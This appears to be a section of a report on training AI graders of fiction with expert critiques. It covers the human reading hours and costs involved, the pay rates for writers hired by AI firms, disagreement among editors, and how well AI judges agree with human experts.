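Fine-tuning a grader on a small number of critiques initially lowered its agreement with Claude. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch, and even their smallest batch began with 3,000 stories.

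Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that about 100 samples can be enough if they contain the expert's full reasoning. Experts who write alone tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. So Zou and Xu had a questioner talk with an expert in fiction and keep asking about whatever the expert left out, which produced 10 to 20 usable samples an hour. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these samples.

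Their evidence is weak. They measured whether fine-tuning made the model's probabilities respond more strongly to the constraints on a creative choice, such as the author's intent or how a real person would behave. The response increased on 20 literary examples, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041, one-sided test). No human scored anything, and the measure doesn't show whether the model writes better stories.

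The interview method may still be worth combining with the loop, because it uses human experts and recovers reasoning that a written critique leaves out. At 10 to 20 samples an hour, 7,500 samples would take 375 to 750 hours of conversation.

### When the expert itself is the reward

Even an expert with unlimited time may not make the grader unnecessary. When Ye and Benton trained the writer directly on Claude's scores for long enough, its stories lost their variety, a failure called mode collapse. They had to stop the training by hand, judging by how far the collapse had gone, and the score at that point became the ceiling. A recovery of 100% therefore means reaching the best score before the stories became too alike.

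The way Claude graded probably contributed to the collapse, because it saw one story at a time and couldn't notice repetition across stories. Ye and Benton also left out the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which might have slowed the collapse.

A human editor could instead read 20 stories together and complain that 12 of them feature a lighthouse keeper. The loop has no obvious way to use that comment, because the grader scores each story separately. It would need another reward for variety across a batch, and somebody would have to decide how much story quality to give up for that variety.

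### Hours of reading

Claude could read 150,000 stories because it is a program. For people, the cost depends on length. At 250 words a minute,

hours = number of texts × words per text ÷ 15,000

The table starts from 100,000 readings, the paper's order-of-magnitude estimate, and applies the three savings. Starting from the implied 150,000 would make every figure 50% higher.

| Readings | Gap recovered with stories | Stories of 1,000 words | Novels of 90,000 words |
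|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 6,700 hours | 600,000 hours |
| 33,000 (3 times fewer) | 100% | 2,200 hours | 200,000 hours |
| 5,000 (20 times fewer) | About 80% | 330 hours | 30,000 hours |
| 2,000 (50 times fewer) | Up to 35% | 130 hours | 12,000 hours |

A full-time reader works about 2,000 hours a year. The 20-fold reduction cuts the reading for short stories from more than three years to two months, and for novels from 300 years to 15, which a team could manage.

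The last column assumes that a model needs as many readings to learn about novels as about short stories, and nobody has tested this. A report on a novel can contain dozens of criticisms, so the model might learn more from each reading. But a novel can go wrong in many more ways, and it is harder to trace a disappointing ending to a decision in chapter 4. The grader would also have to read whole novels well, which AI judges have struggled to do.

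These hours don't include writing the criticism. A 1,000-word story takes four minutes to read, and a useful critique could easily take ten to write, so with short stories, writing would take longer than reading. A novel takes six hours to read, so reading would still take most of the expert's time even if the critique took another hour. Any method that lets an expert judge a novel without reading all of it would therefore save far more time than a quicker form of feedback.

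The loop also makes training wait for the readers. In the smallest fine-tuning run, each update used half as many new critiques as the first batch. If 5,000 novels were divided in the same proportions, the first batch would have 2,000 and each of three updates would have 1,000. Readers would need 6,000 hours for each update, or 60 hours each for a team of 100, before training could continue.

### Writers for hire

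AI developers already pay for this kind of judgement, mostly through firms that recruit experts for them. In 2023, Scale AI offered creative writers in English, Japanese and Hindi, preferably with a master's degree or doctorate, $25 to $50 an hour, according to The Star's *AI companies are hiring writers to improve the tech's language and creativity*. Quartz found that Remotasks, a site for small online jobs, offered only $3.24 to $4.51 an hour for creative writing in Turkish and $15.50 for Catalan.

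By 2026, some firms wanted more accomplished writers and paid them more. Mercor's *Writing Expert* listing, from around April, offers $75 to $100 an hour to people with at least ten years' experience and a substantial body of published work. Editors and literary agents can also apply. The job includes judging AI-written novels for structure and thematic depth and giving detailed editorial feedback, which is very close to what the expert does in the training loop.

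Other advertised rates vary widely. Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* reported that Elon Musk's company xAI was offering $40 to $125 an hour, though xAI's *Writing Specialist* listing has since closed to applications. In January 2026, Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* put the top rate for poets at Mercor at $150. OpenTrain AI's *English* (2026), a June listing for experienced creative writers in the United States and Canada, offers $21. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor pays an average of $105 an hour, but that average covers every field, including psychiatrists who can earn up to $350, so it is a poor guide to writers' pay.

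At Mercor's rate of $75 to $100 an hour, the 330 hours of reading for short stories would cost $25,000 to $33,000. The 30,000 hours for novels would cost $2.3 million to $3 million, and reading all 100,000 novels would cost $45 million to $60 million. A large AI company could afford the $2.3 million to $3 million. Finding enough suitable readers might be harder, although Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors across all fields in 2025.

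Outsiders can't tell what developers do with the feedback, because workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements and job listings rarely name the developer. CBS News interviewed Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week giving this feedback and compares the models to fledgling writers. She looks at structure, characterisation and clumsy transitions. Developers might use comments like hers to train a grader, to help choose between drafts, or only to test a finished model.

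Experts may also use AI to write their criticism. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing it. A developer who unknowingly bought such critiques would be paying human rates to repeat Ye and Benton's experiment.

Which writers agree to train models affects whose taste the models learn. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers among the people who do this work. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan described an offer from Mercor in late 2026 as a moral dilemma. If many established authors refuse, the available critics will differ from the literary world as a whole, perhaps in taste as well as income.

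### Experts who disagree

Claude's scores varied from one reading to the next, but that kind of noise averages out over many stories. Human editors also differ in what they want from a story, so averaging their opinions can favour a compromise, as it can with ordinary users. Take three invented endings for the novel about Owen and his brother:

| Ending | Editor A | Editor B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
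| Owen throws the float into the harbour, with no explanation | 85 | 45 | 65 |
| He throws it and explains why | 45 | 85 | 65 |
| The float never reappears | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A writer trained on the average would drop the float, although each editor has a favourite that scores 15 points higher than that version.

Written criticism could help, because it shows that the editors disagree about explanation but not about the float. But a grader trained on both sets of critiques would still have to give one score. A developer could label each critique with the editor's name and ask the grader to judge as editor A would, so that its scores reflect one coherent taste. That might take several thousand readings per editor, unless the grader could apply what it learned from one editor to the next.

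How serious this is depends on how much experts differ. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied 101 readers who had rated 1,471 stories across five earlier datasets. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and changes in mood, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mainly lay readers, cared most about readability and rich vocabulary. The second, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

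If experts mostly share a profile, a panel of editors might be consistent enough to train a grader. However, the critics and lay readers in this study came from different datasets and answered different questions about different stories, so some of the division between them may reflect the datasets. Two experts can also care about the same feature but want opposite things from it, as the two editors of Owen's story did.

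*HoWToBench* (2026), a test of AI writing, reports more encouraging agreement among its human experts, who agreed fairly well with a kappa of 0.56. Five AI judges also agreed well among themselves, but two of them correlated very poorly with the human experts. So Claude could give consistent verdicts that match those of other AI models but not those of editors. Tutone and colleagues found a similar mismatch with human-written stories. They compared an AI judge's marks with people's on 11 qualities, and only elaboration had a rank correlation above 0.30.

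Experts may also know things about a story that they can't write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of readers' shared taste can be put into words, using votes, prizes and editorial decisions on 2.8 million texts, including stories from r/WritingPrompts. One model predicted readers' choices only from each text's scores on a long list of written criteria, while another could read the text. On the Reddit stories, the first model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time and the second 79.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The written criteria therefore accounted for 57% of the second model's improvement over guessing.

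The true share could be higher. The paper also reports that removing misleading cues unrelated to quality lowers the second model's result to about 74%, in which case the criteria would account for nearly 70%.

For experts' lists of the best stories, Spangher and colleagues found no gap. This suggests that experts' taste is easier to put into words than the crowd's, which is encouraging for written criticism. But experts' selections were often harder to predict, and the second model may also have missed some of the taste behind them. A critique of one story can also teach a grader more than a general criterion does, because the grader sees the critic's comments together with the passage they describe.

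The safest conclusion from Ye and Benton's experiment is that criticism taught a small grader one consistent judge's taste much more efficiently than scores did. With several human editors, the same number of readings would probably teach the grader less, since it would need some of them to learn which editors disagree with each other. No one has run the loop with human critics. The closest study in fiction, by Li and colleagues, used screenwriters' choices, but an AI model supplied the reasons for those choices.

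Research on patents shows why human readers need to check the result. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an attorney and an AI judge scored the same drafts. Their scores correlated well overall (0.72), mainly because of the figures and the disclosure of the invention, but the correlation was only 0.10 on the strength of the legal claims. According to the paper, a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see an improvement, though the comparison involved only one attorney.

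An editor could do the equivalent check on Ye and Benton's stories in about 13 hours by reading 100 stories from before training and 100 from after it, in random order.
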